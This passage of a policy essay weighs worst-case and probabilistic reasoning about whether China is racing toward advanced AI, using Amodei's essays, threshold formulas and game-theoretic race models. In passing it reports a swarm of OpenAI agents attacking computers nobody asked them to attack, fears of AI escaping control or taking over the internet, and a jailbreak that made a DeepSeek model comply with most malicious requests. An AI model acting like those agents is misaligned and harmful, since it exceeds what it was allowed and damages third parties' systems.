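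A better defence for a company in that position is that it does less harm at the frontier than a careless developer would in its place. Anthropic has long argued for its own work this way: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. They can study the strongest systems, warn governments, and show competitors that safety measures are affordable. This defence does not assume that the company's work makes no difference, so Glover's side effects do not refute it, but they must be weighed against the benefits. A careless company can learn from a careful one's breakthroughs, as DeepSeek did from o1, and the careful company's presence can make the race look respectable.

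Glover also imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job to do it slowly. He worries that the constant pretence would spread to the rest of the scientist's life. An AI company's trouble is more likely to be commercial. It has to keep up with its competitors to stay at the frontier, and each compromise on safety can seem necessary to have influence later.

To use this defence, the company must also specify which developer it claims to be more careful than. If that developer is another American company, China is irrelevant. If it is Chinese, the company needs evidence about how that developer treats safety, which is as hard to get as evidence about its plans. But the company can document its own conduct by showing which releases it delayed for testing, how long it waited, and what it lost by waiting.

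## The view that the worst should be assumed about a rival

People who assume the worst about a rival think it is reckless to give claims about China no weight until someone proves them, because a government that cannot find out what Beijing is doing would then have to plan as though Beijing were hiding nothing. They admit that the evidence about China's plans is thin, but they expect thin evidence from a rival that has reasons to hide what it is doing. Their rule therefore reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants the government to relax must produce good evidence that the rival is not dangerous.

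### Intentions and capabilities

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the view its best-known academic form in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, and that states want to survive and think carefully about how to do it. He also assumes that every great power has some means of attacking the others, and that none can be certain how the others will use theirs. He concludes that great powers fear one another, and that each tries to become much stronger than the rest because that is the safest position.

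In the interview *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer says that Kenneth Waltz, an influential earlier theorist, tried to explain why states compete for security by assuming only that there is no world government and that states seek to survive. Mearsheimer thinks the explanation must also assume that states are uncertain about each other's intentions. Two states that knew each other to be harmless would have little reason to arm, even without a world government to keep the peace.

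Mearsheimer is surely right that states can't be certain of a rival's intentions. Nobody can prove what Xi Jinping wants, and his successor may want something else. But a government can be uncertain and still think one possibility much more likely than another, and other scholars in Mearsheimer's own tradition hold that states respond to how probable an attack is, not just to whether one is possible. Mearsheimer himself did not treat every possible threat as a reason to act. Early in 2003 he and Stephen Walt argued against invading Iraq because they thought the threat of retaliation would deter Saddam Hussein even if he got nuclear weapons.

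Military planners make a more practical version of the argument, which is that it is safer to plan against what a rival could do than against what it seems to want, because a government can change its intentions overnight but needs years to build a fleet or a missile force. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, reasoned similarly about Germany. He could not tell whether German leaders were deliberately seeking to dominate Europe or were expanding without a real plan. He decided that Britain did not need to know, because a Germany that became dominant by accident would be just as dangerous.

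The most extreme version comes from Dick Cheney, the American vice president under George W. Bush. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that in November 2001 intelligence officials briefed Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that it was not a matter of finding "a preponderance of evidence", the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. The government would therefore act as if the threat were certain even if its analysts still put the chance at 1 per cent.

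### The argument applied to AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this way of thinking to a wide audience in June 2024 with a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He argued that a lead of even a few years would decide a war, as better technology had helped an American-led coalition crush Iraq's army in 1991. He predicted that China's leaders would make an extraordinary effort once they understood what AGI meant, but did not say that China was already racing as hard as it could. This prediction is hard to test, because a lack of Chinese effort in 2024 is what he would have expected. He also warned that American laboratories guarded their secrets too badly to stop China from stealing what it needed.

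Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. A country one or two years ahead could spend some of that time making its systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would be too short for that.

The same idea is central to *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on the models' answers (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them to automate repression, strengthen its army and win customers abroad. Anthropic expects that a close race would lead companies on both sides to release models without enough testing and make governments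 reluctant to regulate. It also thinks the United States would have the best chance of productive safety talks with China from a position of strength.

As evidence about the Chinese Communist Party, Anthropic cites censorship, surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang, hacking, and the army's use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Party already does these things, so in this respect Anthropic assumes less than Cheney did. Anthropic relies on assumptions when it reasons from what the Party does with today's AI to what it would do with a system that nobody has yet built, and how much that system would let it do.

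In January 2026, this fear led Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to think it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By September he had changed his mind, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the creation of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents has attacked computers that nobody asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

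Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Fear of China limits the second step. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any slowing must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, above all the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise projects tied to the Party will pull ahead.

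Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's argument that rival projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and, even if nothing went wrong, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated".

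### Reasons for assuming the worst

Governments do hide dangerous programmes, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons after signing a treaty banning them. An AI project may be easier to hide, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are training. China's progress has also surprised Americans. LawAI, a research institute, describes how the United States seemed comfortably ahead, with at least four companies at the frontier, until DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American reasoning models.

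But an intention is easier to hide than the means of carrying it out. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and outsiders can estimate how many China has. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. A planner who follows the old maxim and looks at capabilities therefore has some idea of how bad the worst case can be, whatever China intends. The estimate is rough, because Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them in other countries.

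A second reason to assume the worst is that a state might never recover from underestimating its rival. States that underestimated a rival's weapons have usually had time to catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the American monopoly had not let Washington dominate it in the meantime. But a state could not catch up with a rival that had gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that belief in irreversible dominance for whoever reached AGI first helped lead the Biden administration to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Losing control of an AI system might also be irreversible.

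Defenders of the rule also say that America would waste money and take some needless risks if it wrongly assumed that China was racing, but might lose its independence if it wrongly assumed that China was not. Under Kaplan's formula for criminal trials, the threshold for acting falls to 1 per cent only if ignoring a real threat is 99 times as bad as responding to a false one, since 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

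Cheney's case may have been like that, if the response was to detain and question a few scientists. A race to superintelligence is much more dangerous. If racing adds a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, and we ignore its other harms, a 1 per cent threshold makes sense only to someone who thinks that losing to China would be about five times as bad as extinction (99 × 0.05 ≈ 5). There may be good reasons to race at a higher threshold, but applying one requires estimating how likely it is that China is racing, which the one percent doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

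### Applying the rule to one's own AI

Officials might think there is a 1 per cent chance that China is secretly close to superintelligence, and a 5 per cent chance that a rushed American system would escape control. If they treat only the Chinese danger as a certainty, they will race. If they treat both as certainties, they must both race and not race. The rule therefore supports racing only if they apply it to the Chinese danger and use ordinary judgement for the other. Sunstein makes the same objection to the strong precautionary principle, and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) compares Cheney's doctrine to that principle.

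Decision theorists have a more precise version of the rule, called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin gives America no reason to prefer racing to holding back, because the worst outcome of racing is that an American system kills everyone, and the worst outcome of holding back is that a Chinese system does. A defender of racing could answer that American developers are more careful, so an American system is less likely to kill everyone, but maximin takes no account of likelihood.

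Bauschard finds a related inconsistency in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that the same kind of system will obey the state that built it. He partly addresses this by saying that China could dominate democracies even if it avoided the risks. But if nobody can control such a system, there is no prize for winning the race. *China won't win the AI race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a blunt summary of that position, that racing is "competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone".

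Amodei answers that people can control AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay from the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he does not hold that a rival's victory is worse than everything else. But he asks for different amounts of proof. He would have America keep building if there is doubt about China, but would only have it slow down if there is doubt about safety. Anthropic would stop only once it was convinced that safe AI was impossible.

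### A rule without limits

Someone who treats a small chance as a certainty will give the same answer whether the chance is 1 per cent or 90, so no ordinary evidence about China can change that person's mind. Assuming the worst also does not help in choosing a proportionate response. If China is certain to dominate the world unless someone stops it, that could justify skipping a month of testing, but it could equally justify skipping all testing or bombing Chinese data centres.

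The reaction to Amodei's plan suggests how far this view can go. President Trump responded on social media that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him and called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Leavy objected even to laboratory inspections and mandatory tests before release, because he thought they would hinder American models that anyone can download and modify, a field in which he said China already led. Amodei had promised to slow down only within America's lead, but if every delay counts as a defeat, even a safety measure that causes a short delay is unacceptable.

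Mearsheimer's theory applies to every great power, democratic or not. People who assume the worst about China but not about France are relying on further beliefs about the Chinese government, such as that it is more aggressive or less restrained by law. Those beliefs may well be true, but they are claims about a particular state and need evidence like any other claim.

China can also assume the worst about the United States. Two days after Amodei's September essay, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". It was one executive's personal essay, and it mainly proposed that American companies slow down, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator,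 pointed out that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. That description is fair, and a Chinese official who assumes the worst will take the talk of safety as cover for widening the lead.

A large American lead could also provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. When two governments both assume the worst, each can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, which deepens their mistrust. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 reader's letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci suggests a way to take the threat seriously with less of this danger. He would have the two countries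 talk mainly about what both stand to lose, and he notes that Amodei himself mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War.

### Slowing down within a lead

The best reply to these objections is a limited version of the rule. America assumes that China will race, makes sure to stay ahead, and uses whatever lead it has for safety work. A country six months ahead can take up to six months for extra testing. It can also extend its lead by denying China chips or by guarding its models against theft. This is essentially Amodei's position, and it is much more reasonable than Cheney's because it limits the risk that fear of China can justify. For example, a company that is six months ahead could not use competition with China to justify skipping a two-week test.

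America could adopt many safety measures and still easily keep its lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while America has about ten times as much computing power as China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

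Bauschard asks what America's lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. A company cannot use Amodei's rule to work out how much it may slow down without answers to these questions, and the answers vary a great deal.

| Lead in... | Who is ahead | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the best models | United States | At least several months (Anthropic) |
| Computing power | United States | About ten to one (Astral Codex Ten) |
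| Models that anyone can download | China | Three billion downloads of Qwen, a Chinese model, in six months (Leavy) |

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, argues that computing power matters most. Parrack puts America's lead in AI research at only a few months but its advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Since AI systems now do much of the research, more computing power speeds it up. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it work 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. If so, America could use up its lead working on safety and regain it later. This is a good argument for slowing down, though Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal the models.

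That warning points to a problem with the bounded version. Suppose analysts put the American lead at six months, give or take four. Someone who assumes the worst about China's intentions would presumably assume the worst about its progress too, and count on only two months. If China might already have stolen the newest American model, the worst-case lead is zero, which leaves no time for safety. To use the lead, Amodei has to rely on a reasonable estimate of China's progress instead of the worst case. It is hard to see why he should not do the same for China's intentions.

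The lead may also be too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. He writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead is only several months. In its paper, Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its controls. Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. Amodei's follow-up essay proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That delay probably fits within the American lead, but it gives safety researchers only a small part of the time that either man thinks they need.

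A brief Chinese lead is dangerous only if China can quickly turn it into power. Anthropic says that an army could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding lists this among seven assumptions he considers unfounded. Ding's historical research found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Bauschard adds that a better model does not produce drones by itself, since someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers.

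Ding also mocks the prediction that transformative AI will arrive within two years, because he has heard it since 2017. This objection looks weaker now than when he made it in May, because AI has advanced faster since the summer. His point about armies holds up better, but it isn't conclusive, because the history of electricity may be a poor guide if AI can soon do the engineering and planning that slowed earlier technologies down.

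Amodei's argument also depends on the claim that Chinese projects would be more reckless. Shultz says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic's May paper has some evidence about Chinese safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese companies do less to prevent misuse, but they are weak evidence about whether a Chinese system would be more likely to escape its makers' control. The clearest recent failure of that kind was American, and Amodei himself writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry,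 including at Anthropic.

Lifland accepts that America might eventually have to race, but he would put the burden of proof on those who say China won't cooperate. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. America would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed "determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and then as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would use up some of America's lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, but America would learn how China responds to a serious offer.

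## The view that probabilities and stakes should decide, with no fixed burden

Analysts studying America's lead in AI give their best estimate of it and say how far off they may be, rather than assuming the worst or waiting for proof. On the view that probabilities and stakes should decide, a government should treat China's intentions the same way. It should estimate how likely it is that China is racing, without requiring anyone to prove that China is or isn't, and then consider how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction.

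### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

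Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. People who assume the worst about China reason like the doctors, and those who demand proof before anyone takes a risk reason like the courts. Either could be right, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Doctors can accept false alarms because an unnecessary night in hospital does little harm, but an unnecessary race to superintelligence might do a great deal.

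Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave other people to act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves, because one hypothesis can matter to many different decisions. The evidence that a vaccine contains no live polio virus might be good enough for inoculating monkeys but not children. Similarly, the probability that China is racing might be high enough to justify better locks on American laboratories but too low to justify skipping safety tests. An analyst who answers only "yes" or "no" has already decided for someone else how much each mistake matters.

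### A threshold for racing

The threshold probability is how likely it must be that the rival is racing before racing becomes the better choice for a state. Kaplan's formula for criminal trials does not quite fit here because it assumes that convicting a guilty person does no harm, while racing is dangerous even when the rival is racing too.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is racing. Let *D* be how bad its victory would be compared with an AI catastrophe, so that a *D* of 0.5 means half as bad. A racing rival has a chance *w*<sub>H</sub> of winning if we hold back and *w*<sub>R</sub> if we race. The chance of a catastrophe is *c*<sub>H</sub> if we hold back and *c*<sub>R</sub> if we race. The expected harm is then

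holding back: *c*<sub>H</sub> + *p* × *D* × *w*<sub>H</sub>

racing: *c*<sub>R</sub> + *p* × *D* × *w*<sub>R</sub>

Racing is better when its total is lower, which means

*p* × *D* × (*w*<sub>H</sub> − *w*<sub>R</sub>) > *c*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>

The left side is the harm that racing prevents and the right side is the harm that it adds. Dividing gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>) / (*D* × (*w*<sub>H</sub> − *w*<sub>R</sub>))

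The figures below are invented, to illustrate how the threshold moves.

| Catastrophe risk that racing adds | *D* | Cut in the rival's chance of winning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 | 30 points | 33% |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 30 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 10 points | 100% |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 10 points | 250% |

At a threshold of 100 per cent, racing breaks even only if the rival is certain to be racing. At 250 per cent, no evidence about the rival's plans could justify racing, so there is no point in arguing about them.

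The formula gives each side only two options and assumes that only a racing rival can win. It omits the financial cost of racing and any benefit of winning besides stopping the rival. It also treats *p* as fixed, although our racing may push the rival to race.

The most doubtful assumption is that racing adds the same amount of danger whatever the rival does. If China is already racing carelessly, much of the danger exists whether or not America joins in. Suppose that American racing adds 5 points of risk if China is holding back, but only 1 point if China is racing. The threshold in the first row then falls from 33 to 26 per cent, and the one in the third row from 100 to 56 per cent. If American racing adds no danger once China is racing, the formula becomes Kaplan's, and the threshold is always below 100 per cent. But two racing countries could push each other to take greater risks than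 either would alone, and then the threshold would rise.

### When the rival's plans matter

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side has a dominant choice, one that is better for it whatever the other side does. If racing is dominant, the threshold is zero, and a company that wants to race doesn't need to show anything about China's plans.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in three steps. The table gives one side's payoffs. Only their ranking matters to the argument.

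| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only we race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing is our better choice whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Counting the dangers makes a race worse for everyone, but racing is still better in both cases. After the next step, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is strictly correct, but racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races.

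Only the last row gives a country a reason to hold back, provided it expects the other side to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, racing is better when *p* is above two thirds.

So the argument depends on cooperation being worth a lot. Someone who thinks agreements with Beijing are worthless can accept the points about danger and domination, as the table scores them, and still favor racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a stronger argument only in a footnote. Human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race between two countries could be worse for each of them than losing, and a country should hold back even if its rival does not. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race no matter what, because they think no real country is like that.

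Other models are designed to find the point where a prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare the expected loss from a shared catastrophe with what a country gains by speeding up alone. Suppose speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from catastrophe is less than 30 per cent of the difference in value between coming first and second, and a stag hunt if it is more.

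*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the chance that a superintelligence escapes control and destroys humanity. If that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance is above 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. By this reasoning, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who shares their estimate and thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as victory is good.

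In both of these models, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether a country should deploy first or second, because it would harm both countries whichever of them caused it. But Tan's model assumes that the race is already under way, that the rival speeds up by default, and that the loser gets almost nothing. In the terms of the threshold formula, Tan has set *p* at 100 per cent and made *D* very large. The result may be a good guide to what happens in a proven race, but it cannot help to decide whether there is a race, because the model assumes one.

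Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different result because in their model the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A country that pauses makes its own system safe, while a country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If only one country pauses, it may still win, and then no catastrophe happens. When two equally advanced countries both think the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the model's moderate level, the formulas imply that a country should pause even against a racing rival if losing control is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Halving the uncertainty raises this threshold to about 8.9, because the country that pauses is then much more likely to lose.

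These models differ on how much danger we add by racing against a rival that is already racing. Abraham and his colleagues assume we add none, while in the model by Roussel and colleagues we can add quite a lot. Better intelligence about Chinese plans would not settle how much we add.

### What holding back costs

Jeffrey contrasts betting on whether the ice on a lake will hold, where a gambler can choose a small stake, with skating on it, where a skater cannot arrange to fall in only part way. Decisions about holding back are usually more like the bet, since a company can delay a release by two weeks or by six months. The difference between *w*<sub>H</sub> and *w*<sub>R</sub> therefore depends on which kind of holding back is being considered.

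Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, based his estimate of 1 or 2 per cent on the laws safety advocates sought in 2025. He assumed that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, a tenth of 1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a leading model. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. With a 2 per cent loss, America's ten-to-one advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8 to one.

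Alexander equates the ten-to-one advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a loss of 2 per cent sets America back by three to six days.

Suppose, generously, that dropping all these measures would cut China's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. If *D* is 0.5 and China is certain to be racing, this would prevent as much harm as cutting catastrophe risk by half a point. If the measures reduce catastrophe risk by more than that, America should keep them, even if everything Altman told the intelligence officials in 2017 was true.

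Other ways of holding back would cause much longer delays. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is at least ten times as long as the delay implied by Alexander's figures. If America alone paused for several years, China's chance of winning might rise by 30 percentage points or more, although the pause might also prevent much more danger than a few tests would. Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too. Such a pause is an attempt to lower *p*, and the objection that China would win if America stopped applies only if China refuses or cheats.

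### Waiting to learn more

A government that is unsure about China can sometimes find out more before it decides. In the example with a threshold of 33 per cent, officials who think China is as likely as not to be racing should race if they have to choose today, but the expected benefit is equivalent to removing only 2.5 points of catastrophe risk (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.025). If they could learn the truth first, they would race only if China was racing, and the expected benefit would double to 5 points. Starting today would cut China's chance of winning by 30 points, and waiting for the answer would be worthwhile as long as a later start still cut it by more than 20.

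Real intelligence is less reliable than that. A search with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Chinese programme, and no false alarms, would still raise the expected benefit from 2.5 to 4 points, because the officials would hold back if it found nothing. A search with only a 10 per cent chance of detection would not raise it at all, because *p* would stay above the threshold even if the search found nothing, and the officials would race either way.

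Economists have studied the same problem in business investment. Tan explains that a firm considering an investment it cannot undo usually gains by waiting until it knows more, but the fear of coming second makes waiting less valuable. He argues that waiting has almost no value in a race to AGI, because a country that waits would suffer whether its rival failed or succeeded. This argument is persuasive if the rival could finish during the wait, but much less so if the country is several months ahead and wants a few weeks to check a report.

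Information can also make a race more dangerous. In the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but can compete harder when they discover they are close. Both results concern information about capabilities rather than intentions. If America learned that China was not trying to build AGI, it would have less reason to hurry, however many chips China had.

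### If the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured how bad a Chinese victory would be or how much danger a race adds, so a threshold of "33 per cent" can make a guess look like a finding. Jeffrey reported that the most influential statisticians of his time thought there were often no reasonable grounds for giving a hypothesis any probability, and China's secret intentions may be such a case.

Rudner would reply that people who refuse to state such judgements still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". An official who decides to race is acting as though *p* were above the threshold, even if he says that nobody can estimate it. Writing the numbers down also shows people what they disagree about. Two officials may both think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing, but one puts *D* at 0.5 and the other at 0.2. With the other figures as in the first row of the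 table, the first official should race and the second should not. They disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be, so more intelligence on whether China is racing would not settle the matter.

Rough ranges are sometimes enough to decide. If racing adds 5 points of risk, *D* is between 0.2 and 0.5, and racing cuts the rival's chance by 10 to 30 points, then the threshold is at least 33 per cent, so an official who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is racing should hold back. If the official thinks the chance is 50 per cent, these ranges don't settle the question.

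Choosing a starting probability is harder. If the threshold for racing is 33 per cent, an official who knows nothing about China and starts at 50 per cent will race, while one who starts at 10 per cent will hold back. Good evidence would bring them closer together. Without it, the starting probability decides the matter, much as a presumption decides a trial when neither side presents evidence. Having no fixed burden of proof therefore still leaves open what to do when evidence is missing. Officials could start from how often similar claims about rivals have turned out to be true, which is at least better than starting from 50 per cent just because there are two possibilities.

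### Small chances of vast harm

If a harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Jeffrey illustrates this pattern with Socrates, who defended inquiry although he was not sure it could lead to knowledge. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, it makes sense to look even if the chance of success is one in a thousand. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because the possible reward is so great, has the same form. In the first example, someone who thinks that permanent Chinese rule would be 1,000 times as bad as an AI catastrophe will get a threshold of about 1 in 6,000, which amounts to Cheney's doctrine with an even lower threshold.

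But *D* is a ratio, and an AI catastrophe could be vast too. A person who counts the loss of all future freedom under Chinese rule should also count the loss of all future people if humanity dies out. Some people think a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, but 1,000 times worse is much harder to believe. An extreme ratio can also decide the matter in the other direction. Someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than Chinese rule will never race, even with perfect proof that China is racing.

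With stakes this large, small risks that the formula leaves out can also change the answer. Suppose racing added even a 1-in-20,000 chance of the kind of tyranny at home that Katzke and Futerman fear, and that this tyranny would be as bad as the Chinese one. The threshold of 1 in 6,000 would then double. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely. When the formula's answer depends on numbers like these, a government would do better to ignore that answer and decide based on risks it can estimate at least roughly.

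### Who chooses the numbers

An AI company that wants to race can choose estimates that favour racing. In the first example, it might say that racing adds 3 points of risk instead of 5, that *D* is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and that racing would cut China's chance by 40 points instead of 30. None of these changes looks outrageous, but together they lower the threshold from 33 to 11 per cent. A campaigner for a pause could choose 7 points, 0.4 and 20 points, which would raise the threshold to 88 per cent.

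Douglas describes how this can happen even when people examine the same evidence. In a study published in 1978, scientists fed rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. One of these reviews, which industry paid for, made dioxin look less dangerous and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. The reviewers could disagree without lying, because some slides were unclear and they had to decide what counted as a tumour. An analyst deciding whether a Chinese data centre counts as part of an AGI programme has similar room for judgement.

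Decision-makers may also have unusual personal stakes. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a leader might accept a risk that most people would refuse. The Brazilian farmer who never agreed to the race might put *D* at only 0.1, which would make the threshold in the first example 167 per cent. The formula does not determine whose *D* a government should use. An American government that uses only its own citizens' *D* owes the farmer some other justification for the danger.

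One remedy is to have a different group supply each number. Intelligence analysts could estimate *p*, and independent safety testers could estimate how much risk racing adds. The value of *D* is mostly a moral and political judgement, so elected officials should make it in public, not the companies that want to race. Douglas would warn that this division does not fully separate facts from values, because an analyst's estimate also contains judgements about which mistakes to avoid. That is a reason for analysts to publish as much of their reasoning as secrecy allows. Anyone who supplies a number would have to support it, so the duty to produce evidence remains even though neither side has the burden of persuasion.

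Another remedy is to check whether people use the same numbers when those numbers count against a policy they favor. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. He estimates that the safety laws would cut it from 10 times to 9.8. Someone who opposes the laws on the grounds that they would help China, but supports the chip sales, is probably not basing either position on fear of China.

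## What the evidence shows about China's AI aims

Analysts who estimate the probability that China is racing have to infer its leaders' intentions from speeches, plans, budgets and data centres, some of which are much better evidence than others.

### Talk and costly signals

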